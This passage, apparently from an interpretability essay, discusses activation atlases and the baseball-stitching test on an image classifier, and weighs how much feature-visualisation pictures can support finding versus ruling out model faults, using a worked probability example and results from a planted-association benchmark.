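1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the resulting points in two dimensions so that similar activations lie close together.
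3. Divide the map into cells and average the activations in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualisation of each average, and label it with the category it supports most.

In a blog post about the work, Carter (2019) describes the atlas for "great white shark". It showed water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. This suggested that the network confused the red stitching on a baseball with a shark's open mouth. To test this, the researchers added part of a photograph of a baseball to an image that the network had classified as a grey whale, and the classification changed to "great white shark".

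The result would be equally strong evidence if the idea had come from a lucky guess, because any distortion in the atlas could have wasted the researchers' time but couldn't have made the network change its answer. The test doesn't establish what role the stitching played. That would require trying both a plain white ball and red stitching on some other object, preferably with many background images.

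### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Using pictures to form hypotheses takes little effort, and a wrong hypothesis does limited harm if a separate test follows. Pictures can also suggest cues that nobody would have thought to test. Casper and colleagues make a related argument for synthetic pictures, which can show features that no available dataset contains.

This use still has a drawback, because pictures affect which hypotheses people consider. Viewers notice things they can name and point to, such as a feeder or a fork. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss cues without a location, such as a person's gender, and every method in the planted-association benchmark failed on styles. If researchers test only what the pictures suggest, they may never test for faults that involve such cues.

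Certifying a model means claiming that it lacks certain faults, and pictures are much weaker evidence for that. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a particular fault, and pictures reveal the fault half the time when it is present and never raise a false alarm. If nobody sees anything suspicious, the chance falls only to 11% (0.10/0.90). If a second method with the same detection rate also finds nothing, and it misses faults independently of the first, the chance falls to 6%.

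Ordinary test sets also have gaps, so a reduction from 20% to 6% is a fair argument for using pictures in certification if researchers have measured how often people find the kind of fault in question. But the planted-association benchmark gives a detection rate for artificial faults, with the right answer always among the options, and the rate for natural faults could be much lower. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can tamper with a network's visualisations.

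Different methods may also miss the same faults. Casper and colleagues recommend combining methods because each tends to produce different pictures, and this may well help with patches and objects. But all nine methods failed on styles. If the possible fault in the example were a style that no method could reveal, the chance that it exists would still be 20% after any number of searches.
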